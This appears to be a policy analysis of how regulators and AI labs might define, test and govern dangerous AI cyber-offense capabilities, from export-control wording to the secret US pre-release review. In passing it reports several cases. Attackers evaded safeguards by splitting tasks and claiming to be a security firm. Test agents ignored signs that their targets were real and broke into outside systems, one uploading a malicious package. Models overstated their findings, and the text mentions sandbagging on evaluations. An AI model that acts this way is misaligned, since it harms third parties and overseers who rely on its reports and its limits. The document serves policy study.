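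| Rewrite this program so that a named antivirus product misses it | High | High | Medium | Low | Low |

Most organizations would presumably answer the requests in the top two rows and refuse the one at the bottom. The exploit is the contested case. Unlike a ban on "hacking topics", the framework makes clear that refusing this request would hinder defenders, while answering it would risk misuse.

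The best reason to judge a request by its content is that content is harder to fake than a claim about who is asking. Anyone can say they are a penetration tester, but a request for ransomware still asks for ransomware. The weakness is that Calif's researchers and the firewall intruder could have sent identical requests for a PHP exploit. A content test would produce the same result for both, so it would either block the researchers or let the intruder through.

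Attackers can also make each request look harmless. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the operators broke their attacks into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude separately, without the context that would have shown their combined purpose. Scanning a network or testing whether a password works is routine in isolation. One criticism of topic bans in the framework is that they fail when users divide up a request. Judging requests by their substance probably helps when a request is disguised, but it helps much less when each piece is ordinary. The company then has to judge what the agent does over time, across a whole session or account.

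### By autonomy and scale

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) describes the danger in those terms. The agents in its title are AI systems that can conduct multi-stage cyber campaigns on their own, at a level rivaling today's top criminal hacking groups or state-linked groups. An agent that only finds a flaw does not qualify, nor does one that needs an expert to tell it what to do after each step.

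The argument for this approach is that attackers have long been short of skilled labor. A group with ten good hackers can run only a limited number of careful intrusions at a time, and agents that do the hackers' work remove that limit. But of the six defensive activities, only authorized penetration testing requires a whole intrusion to run unattended.

The 2025 campaign is the best-documented example. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each intrusion. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools, so little about its techniques was new. The new element was how much work the agents did without direction,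 which a definition based on technique would not cover.

The campaign also shows how such a definition can fail. People chose the targets, approved the main steps, and had to check Claude's results because it sometimes overstated its findings or claimed to have credentials that did not work. A rule limited to agents that need no human help would therefore not have covered the campaign. Lowering the requirement to "mostly autonomous" would cover the 2025 campaign, but also many commercial products, including services that continually attack a client's network to find weaknesses before someone else does.

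China's draft uses numerical indicators for autonomy, though in an entry about agents in general, not hacking. 荣 lists the indicators. An agent technology would be restricted if it met the indicators in any one row of this table.

| Ability | Minimum size | Required performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the subtasks |
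| Cooperation | At least 60 agents working at once | No more than twice the time a single agent needs, with at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, and 90% success when combining three or more |

A separate set of conditions covers an agent technology only if it meets all three. It must make decisions at least 20 steps deep or coordinate at least 10 agents, respond to complex, changing situations within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units, and beat 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks. 荣 thinks these conditions are aimed at military uses but could also cover the technology behind AI players of *StarCraft II*.

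Numbers like these give exporters something to test against, which the 2013 definition did not, but none of them measures anything about computer security. Twenty subtasks is modest work for an agent that prepares a company's accounts, and 荣 expects the productivity agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu to be the most likely to fall under the entry if those companies move them abroad. A small agent that is extremely good at exploiting one kind of firewall could stay below every threshold. A rule about hacking also has to specify what the agent is doing, because autonomy is only a measure of how much it can do without help.

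The prohibited entry for agents in sensitive settings deals with this by requiring both high performance and a sensitive use. The same approach kept the 2013 control on traffic-monitoring systems narrow, and it could work for cyber capability. A control could, for instance, cover agents that can both carry out a long chain of steps unaided and get through several stages of an intrusion.

Defenders want automation too, and some Chinese institutions reward it. In the same month as the draft, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, announced the first results of its assessment of vulnerability-finding agents. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reports that a system from the security company 360 was the first in the country to pass. The assessment has 12 requirements in four areas: variety of targets, task complexity, degree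 of automation and accuracy of findings. It favors highly automated products, but a regulator could use the same four areas to decide which products are too dangerous to export.

Scale distinguishes attack from defense slightly better than autonomy does, provided the rule counts separate owners rather than devices. Iván Arce's administrator from the 2015 debate wanted to check 3,000 devices belonging to one company, while the intruder who used the PHP flaws narrowed the search to 240 firewalls belonging to many organizations with no connection to the intruder. Counting devices would make the administrator look worse. Counting owners would still misclassify services that scan the whole internet to warn people about exposed machines. Unlike the intruder, those services don't break into the machines they find.

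### By whether the owner agreed

The most natural way to tell attack from defense is by whether the system's owner gave permission. Criminal law already uses this test, as do the 2017 exclusion for software updates and the condition on misuse in License Exception ACE. Permission can be the only difference between a penetration test and an intrusion.

But permission depends on the particular job, while a control list describes products. The same agent can be used with the system owner's permission on one job and without it on the next. A drafter can therefore make permission a condition on who may use a capability and how, but still needs one of the other descriptions to specify the capability.

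A rule based on consent also requires someone to check that the user has permission, and an AI company normally sees only what the user types. The operators of the 2025 campaign told Claude that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and were carrying out defensive tests. If a claim like that is enough, the rule won't stop attackers who lie.

The check can also fail when nobody lies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, without the owners' consent. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and believed it themselves, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. In one incident Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

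Anthropic blamed the models as well as the configuration. It judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. A human tester who noticed an unfamiliar company's name on a login page would probably stop and call the client, but these agents carried on despite comparable hints.

This complicates legal tests that depend on what a company has "reason to know", such as the condition on misuse in License Exception ACE. In the test incidents, the agent encountered signs during its work that authorization was missing, but the people responsible apparently did not see them in time. A rule written for agents would need to specify whether a company has reason to know something that only its agent has encountered. If the company does not, it has an incentive to avoid checking what its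 agents encounter.

Enforcing permission outside the model is safer. An owner can prove control of a website by placing a file there that the tester specifies, and a company can then block the agent's network access to everything that has not passed such a check. A drafter could make this a condition for running highly capable agents against live systems. It would not depend on the user's honesty or the agent's judgment, so a working block would have prevented the September incidents. The block could also be set up wrongly, as the test environment was.

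Consent does little to distinguish attack from defense before an agent touches anyone's machine. Searching open-source code such as PHP's requires nobody's permission, and the firewall intruder prepared the exploits before connecting to any victim. A rule requiring permission for live targets would not have covered that stage, when much of the technical work took place and an AI agent could have helped most.

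## Setting and measuring the threshold

A drafter who has described a dangerous ability also has to set a capability threshold, the stated level of ability at which extra safeguards, review or restrictions begin. The US government's cyber threshold is classified, so the most useful public examples are those AI laboratories wrote for their own models. Most of these thresholds rely on phrases like "hardened targets", and the test scores used to judge whether a model has reached them depend heavily on how many tries the agent gets.

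### The laboratories' thresholds

The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real attacks | Strong security during development, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use |
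| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a broad goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security standards |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough extra help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Tighter security for the weights, plus a reviewed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before external release |
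| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in this policy | None |

OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.6-Sol at High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI should have stopped development until it had specified its standards for Critical models. Instead, it tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. This may comply with the framework if the new controls count as the missing standards, but OpenAI did not describe them that way in the announcement.

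Google DeepMind's level doesn't specify a target, success rate or amount of human help, so the company relies on tests and expert judgment to decide whether a model has reached it. The company sets "alert thresholds" below the level so that it can examine a model more closely before the model reaches it. If a model passes an alert threshold but the company thinks the model is still far from the level, it may move the alert threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

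Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its tiers for cyber offense are in a separate framework, which it published to comply with California's AI transparency law, SB 53. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners even though that policy has no cyber threshold. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber part of the model's system card, it did so because the model could find zero-days and write working exploits for them with little human steering.

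In October 2024, Anthropic also stopped naming its decisive tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests kept changing. Its current policy calls for "a strong argument" that a model is safe. That standard is sensible for a company that can revise its own judgment, but it would work less well in law because a developer could not predict whether a model would pass. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

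### The words that carry the judgment

Whether a model counts as High or Critical depends a lot on what "hardened" means. The firewalls that an intruder took over through the PHP flaws were security products, but they ran unsupported versions of PHP, so assessors could disagree about whether they were hardened. A regulator could avoid this disagreement by specifying a test machine with named software, every patch released before a given date, and the standard protections switched on.

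OpenAI's Critical level also requires exploits in "many" systems. An agent that could break into every firewall of one popular brand, but nothing else, might not meet this condition, even though it could get into a huge number of networks.

The amount of human involvement also matters. In the 2025 espionage campaign, AI did most of the tactical work, but people still made a few important decisions in each intrusion. That looks like High rather than Critical, because the AI removed much of the labor that limits such campaigns, but people did more than set a broad goal. A system that needed only one human approval per intrusion would also fall short of Critical if the definition is read literally, even though the approval might take a few seconds.

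OpenAI has two numerical definitions of "severe harm." The *Preparedness Framework* defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost $10 billion would be severe only under the second definition.

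The two documents nevertheless describe the top level of cyber ability in almost the same words, so lowering the dollar figure for harm more than a hundredfold did not change what a model must be able to do to reach that level. OpenAI seems to use the harm figures to explain why it watches for cyber abilities, and the wording about targets and human intervention to set the threshold. This is probably unavoidable, since nobody can observe the harm from a model before its release. A regulator can use expected harm to justify a threshold, but has to define the threshold by something a test can measure.

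METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) describes a capability level at which a model can carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than roughly the cost of hiring human experts. A model reaches this level when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the framework as a template for developers, not as a statement of its own views.

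Two testers using the same challenges could check that and get similar answers. The draft's numbers are only illustrative, and the best models of 2026 may well have passed them. The draft would also have developers protect the weights of such a model to RAND's Security Level 3, which covers most malicious attackers. Google DeepMind recommends a somewhat lower level for its cyber threshold, partly because it expects automated defense to limit the damage from a stolen model.

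### What each kind of test measures

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the agent succeeds if it retrieves the text. Scoring is automatic, so a lab can run hundreds of these tasks on each new model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI linked its recent models' progress to their ability to work longer on their own.

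When scores had reached 76%, OpenAI still described High as a level that its upcoming models could reach, so these scores do not translate directly into a threshold. The tasks are also easier than real hacking, because the agent knows that somebody planted a way in and usually nobody is watching for intruders. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could get through a defended network, although a very low score is fairly good evidence that it couldn't.

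Vulnerability benchmarks test whether an agent can find, reproduce or write exploits for flaws in real software, which are separate skills. On Anthropic's exploit test, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate was 13.7% and GLM-5.3's was 12.2%. A threshold of 13% would have covered only Claude Mythos Preview, even though a gap this small could easily be due to chance. A regulator would do better to allow a margin of error, or to require more attempts when a result is close to the threshold.

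Such benchmarks can also overstate ability if a model saw the flaws or their fixes during training. Testers can avoid this by using recently discovered flaws, but they have to keep replacing them with newer ones. A benchmark of exploits also covers only part of an intrusion. It doesn't measure whether the agent can choose a target, avoid detection or find the valuable data once inside.

Simulated networks test more of the intrusion. Testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, build a copy of a company's network and record how far the agent gets. The score can be the share of runs that reach the final goal or the average share of steps completed. An agent that always completes only the first four of five steps would score 0% on the first measure and 80% on the second. The first measure is more relevant if the concern is fully autonomous attacks,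 and the second if a human could take over for the last step.

Simulations often leave out the staff and security teams who might notice an intruder. However, the four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests are evidence that performance in a simulation can carry over to real networks. The incidents were not designed as an experiment, so they cannot provide a success rate.

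Uplift studies test people as well as models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the basic design with an example from biology. Novices attempt the core steps of a simulated attack, some with access to a model and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. A cyber version could ask novices to break into a test network.

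Comparing how people perform with and without a model is the most direct way to test a threshold like Google DeepMind's, which is about the extra help a model gives. But human studies are slow and need many participants. Suppose that two of 20 people succeed without the model and eight of 20 succeed with it. Even this fourfold difference narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. By the time researchers have recruited enough people, the developer may have released another model. Researchers also learn little from studying novices about what experts gain, which matters for OpenAI's High threshold because it is largely about letting attackers do more of what they can already do.

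A bottleneck analysis divides an attack into stages and identifies where the model helps most. For example, a group that succeeds 90% of the time at each of four stages but only 10% of the time at a fifth, gaining privileges, has about a 7% chance of completing the attack (0.9⁴ × 0.1). A model that raises the success rate for gaining privileges to 50% increases that chance to about 33%, while one that makes the other four stages perfect increases it only to 10%.

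An average score across all five stages would misleadingly rank these two models as equal, because each raises the group's average from 74% to 82%. But the analysis depends on good estimates of what attackers can already do, which are hard to get for secretive groups. It also assumes that attackers keep to the same route, when they might avoid a difficult stage by buying stolen passwords.

### How repeated attempts change the result

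An agent can look unreliable or dangerous depending on how many attempts the tester allows. If it succeeds in 20% of independent attempts, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
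| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In METR's example, an agent has a 20% success rate on eight-hour challenges with a single try. With four tries, it succeeds at least once 59% of the time. A rule that requires 50% reliability but does not fix the number of attempts would let a developer and a regulator reach opposite conclusions from the same runs.

The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, which is often false. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts on each of ten programs and succeeds in 20 of the 100 attempts. It might have a 20% chance per attempt on every program, so ten tries would break about nine of them. Or it might always break two of the programs and never the other eight, so more tries would not help. The overall success rate is 20% in both cases, so testers should report both that rate and how many different targets the agent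 broke.

Repeated attempts are also much more useful at some stages of an intrusion than at others. An attacker who has downloaded the software can try an exploit hundreds of times on a private copy without alerting anyone. On a live network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. If an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts and defenders detect half of its failures, its chance of getting in before they catch it is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%. If they detect only a tenth, the chance rises to about 71%. A single limit on attempts does not suit both situations, so a drafter could allow many tries at writing an exploit but end a network test as soon as the monitoring software detects the agent.

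A model can cross a threshold based on cost without any change in its abilities, because the price of computing can fall. If an agent's attempt costs $200 in computing and works 20% of the time, the attacker pays $1,000 per success on average. That is less than the $1,200 for an expert who needs eight hours and charges $150 an hour. At a 5% success rate, the agent's average cost is $4,000 and the expert is cheaper. But if the price of computing then falls by three quarters, the agent with the 5% success rate also costs $1,000 per success.

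A workable threshold has to fix the number of attempts, the budget, the tools and the target. For example, it might cover an agent that writes a working exploit for at least half of 40 listed programs, with ten attempts at each program and at most $200 spent per attempt. The agent would have a debugger but no internet access, and all standard protections would be switched on. Every number is debatable, but two laboratories could at least run the same test. China's draft list has numbers for general agents, but they do not measure hacking ability.

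### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

Elicitation means using better prompts, tools and scaffolding to get a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who does this badly will underestimate the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on three benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. A regulator who doesn't know whether a score reflects low or high elicitation can't tell how close the model is to the threshold.

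In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolding keeps improving. That seems right, since attackers can work on a model for as long as they like after its release, while the laboratory may have had days or weeks. Anthropic's policy once specified how much computing power to use for elicitation and how wide a safety buffer to keep. In 2024, the company replaced those figures with a general duty to match the effort it expects from adversaries, explaining that evaluation science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

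Safety training can also lower a score, because a model that refuses to write exploits will fail a test of writing them. Testers who want to measure ability therefore need a version with few safeguards. A model might also deliberately perform worse when it recognizes a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging, or else a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

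Testers can also miss real ability by running too few attempts. An agent with a 20% success rate fails ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time, which might lead a tester to conclude that it cannot do the task. Ruling out a 20% success rate with 95% confidence takes 14 failures in a row, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299. Testers can afford that many attempts on short tasks, but they are expensive for simulations of a whole network, which are the tests closest to a real attack.

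A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. Claude Mythos Preview saturated nearly all existing cyber benchmarks. Laboratories had used low scores to show that a model was below a threshold, and a saturated benchmark cannot provide that evidence. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that tests of dangerous capabilities in general are becoming saturated. It suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved yet. In security, that would mean searching for unknown flaws (zero-days) in current software, and someone would have to report and fix any that the models found.

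A high score on a saturated test does not prove that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI says its routine evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new level, but cannot establish that it has. The rule has to specify what happens in the wide range of cases where tests do neither. OpenAI has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, and its August statement about Astra used the same reasoning. This approach protects against missing a dangerous model, but it also means that a developer with poor tests would face more restrictions than one with good tests. A regulator may want to give developers that incentive to improve their tests, as long as they can buy or build good ones.

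### Compute, parameter count and rank

Because testing is difficult, lawmakers have looked for simpler proxies. The best known is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to handle dangerous exploits to measure it.

However, developers keep getting more ability out of the same compute. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the operation count includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training.

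Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss quite capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that such a threshold had left the break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

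The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN's post noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶. The same commenter guessed that Claude Opus 4.8 used less. If both guesses are correct, the higher threshold would have covered the models that worried the US government in June but missed Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable in the Amazon case.

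A fixed compute threshold also loses coverage every year as algorithms become more efficient. Anthropic's scaling policy uses a threefold yearly efficiency gain as an example. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Cutting the threshold tenfold would therefore offset only about two years of gains, and it would cover many harmless models in the meantime. Compute is more useful for deciding which models to test than which ones are dangerous, and even for that purpose the threshold needs regular revision.

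Parameter count, the number of weights in a model, is a worse proxy because a developer could stay under a limit on parameters by training a smaller model for longer. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model learns from. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion would reach it after about 170 trillion. Neither the parameter count nor the initial training data reflects what a model learns later. GLM-5.3's unexpected gains in cyber ability came during post-training, when the number of parameters normally stays the same.

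In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considered it better than compute alone, because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. The first objection is probably decisive for a cyber threshold, because two models could predict text equally well but differ greatly in hacking ability if only one had practiced writing exploits.

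A threshold based on leaderboard rank could cover the wrong models. A rule covering the five top-ranked models would always cover five, however many were dangerous. A model could also escape the rule by falling to sixth place without becoming any less able to break into a network, and developers might keep their strongest models off the leaderboard. Rank is easy to look up, though, and it does carry some information. Apollo Research's forecasts predicted benchmark scores from models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

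### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

Whether a capability is new depends on when it is assessed. IT Brief New Zealand describes an example from Anthropic's draft method for scoring bypasses, which involves Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A model that could identify Log4Shell before its public disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal, but the same ability gives them nothing now because ordinary scanners can already identify the flaw.

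A threshold can therefore stay fixed or move with what is already available. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide which kinds of risk to track, asking whether an outcome was possible with tools such as those available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Its release decisions are more flexible, because it may consider what other public models can do. If a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

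There is a good argument for a moving threshold. If anyone can download a model that writes a certain kind of exploit, restricting another model with the same ability mainly hinders its legitimate users. A fixed threshold would also cover more and more ordinary products, as the old limits on encryption key length did, and might eventually require licenses for most general coding agents.

The danger is that the threshold rises without anyone deciding to raise it. If a rule let each developer release a model up to 10% better than the best one available, ten successive releases at that limit would increase the permitted ability by a factor of 2.6, yet every developer could truthfully argue that it had added little. The comparison also depends on the weakest safeguards in the industry, so one careless release would loosen the rule for everyone. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by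 requiring the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small, and to get board approval when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision.

A threshold that refers to "hardened" targets can rise even if its wording stays the same, because an agent needs more skill to break in as defenders patch more flaws and switch on better protections. The same agent might qualify as dangerous against the typical network of 2026 but not that of 2028. This is reasonable if the purpose is to prevent real break-ins, but test results then go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Old networks also remain in use, as in the case of the firewalls with unsupported PHP.

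It is probably better to keep the measurement fixed and change its consequences over time. A regulator could test every model against the same dated set of targets, so that results from different years remain comparable, and add newer targets when the old ones become too easy. At set intervals, it could review what a given score should trigger, taking into account how many other models have reached it. If rivals caught up, a model's score would stay the same, but the regulator might decide that requiring a license no longer served any purpose.

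## Deciding who sets the threshold and how much is public

In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, decides which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. The test is classified, and the White House has not published the rules for using it. The European Union and California have published their descriptions of cyber risk but leave most of the measuring to the companies that make the models.

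### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

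- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose the trusted partners that get early access

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which is longer than a product cycle, according to the LessWrong essay *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

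The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency. Strictly, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, but it could also mean deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both and objects that nobody outside would catch the director's mistakes.

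On either reading, the Commerce Department has only a consulting role. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) told clients to expect the criteria to be a focus of rulemaking and stakeholder engagement. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor instead predicted that the process would operate as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking, and so far its prediction looks more accurate.

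Two clauses limit the order's legal effect. Under the first, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. Under the second, the order gives no one a right they could enforce against the government in court. A developer can therefore stay out of the process, but one that takes part cannot use the order to challenge a designation.

The clause on licensing restricts only what officials may do under that section, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the two measures a "stark contradiction". That seems too strong as a legal claim, but developers could reasonably conclude that declining to cooperate was risky.

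OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 supports the think tank's broader argument. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, which chief executive Sam Altman called "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for broad release. OpenAI evidently followed a restriction it did not want, without any public legal order. The episode does not show whether the government would have punished a refusal.

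### The framework of August 2026

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials presented the final version to a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies that attended largely have to rely on memory.

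Nearly everything the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios, for its *Scoop* article, that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework reportedly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". One source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

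Only "closed-source" is reasonably clear. A model can stop being "state-of-the-art" when a better one appears, and a threshold based on leaderboard rank has the same weakness. A "national security risk" need not involve hacking, although the order's threshold is about cyber capabilities. The NSA may have a precise classified threshold that fills these gaps, but a developer would still have to guess when to come forward.

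During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the test results more relevant to the product customers will get, but officials may see a model only after its developer has used it internally for some time. The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face in July involved an unreleased model. The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report such incidents.

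Several officials conduct the review, rather than a single office. The NSA has a leading part, and its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The agency may therefore have a conflict of interest, because early access to a powerful hacking model is useful for its own work, which gives it a reason to set the threshold low. But few other agencies know as much about what a skilled attacker can do.

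### The lawsuit over the documents

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. It also sought the names of the participating companies and the program's legal authority. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

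In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

- a seven-page framework for covered models, dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on legal authority
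- 28 emails and letters to AI laboratories, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The correspondence with laboratories begins on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers before they had finished writing the rules for it. The first message came a day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and Commerce's decision to let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, though the index does not name the models.

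The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, but the executive order classifies only the benchmarking process, and officials had let companies mark up a draft of the framework. The final text may contain sensitive details of the test, but it is unlikely that all seven pages do. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### The case for a secret test

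There are good reasons to keep at least part of the test secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed offensive benchmarks could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. A criminal group with an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) would get a set of exercises and a way to score them. Publishing the tasks would be even worse if they used real flaws that nobody had fixed.

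Developers could also game a public test. A company might train its model to refuse the listed tasks, or to do badly on them, while leaving it able to attack similar software. Published tasks also tend to end up in training data, which inflates later scores.

A classified test can also reflect what the government knows about foreign hackers, including techniques it has seen but does not want to disclose. A Semafor column argues that the real use of the guidelines is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, and that a government would want to keep any advantage in cyber offense or defense private anyway.

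### The case against secret rules

Those arguments justify hiding test questions, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the definition, the procedure or the reasons for a decision. Semafor itself notes that there are no secret methods for approving drugs. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compares AI oversight in ARI's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* to bank regulation, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation.

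Without a public definition, a small company whose new model is unusually good at finding flaws cannot tell whether to notify the government. Large laboratories can plan their releases around rules that their competitors have never read. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

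The advantage to large companies is not entirely clear, because they also bear the burden of the review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies trying to catch up may face fewer obstacles because the framework excludes open-weight models. But some of those companies worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

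Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Suppose a model is covered if it completes at least half of 40 hidden tasks, and each task is a fair sample of what the model can do. A model whose true success rate is 45% would pass about 32% of the time by luck. With 400 tasks, the chance would fall to about 2.5%. A developer that cannot learn the number of tasks cannot tell whether a designation was a close call. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but does not require them to.

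Wrongly clearing a model would be more dangerous than wrongly flagging one, because the cleared model could go on sale without further review. Researchers outside the government might notice that the test had missed a skill attackers use, but only if they knew roughly what the test covered.

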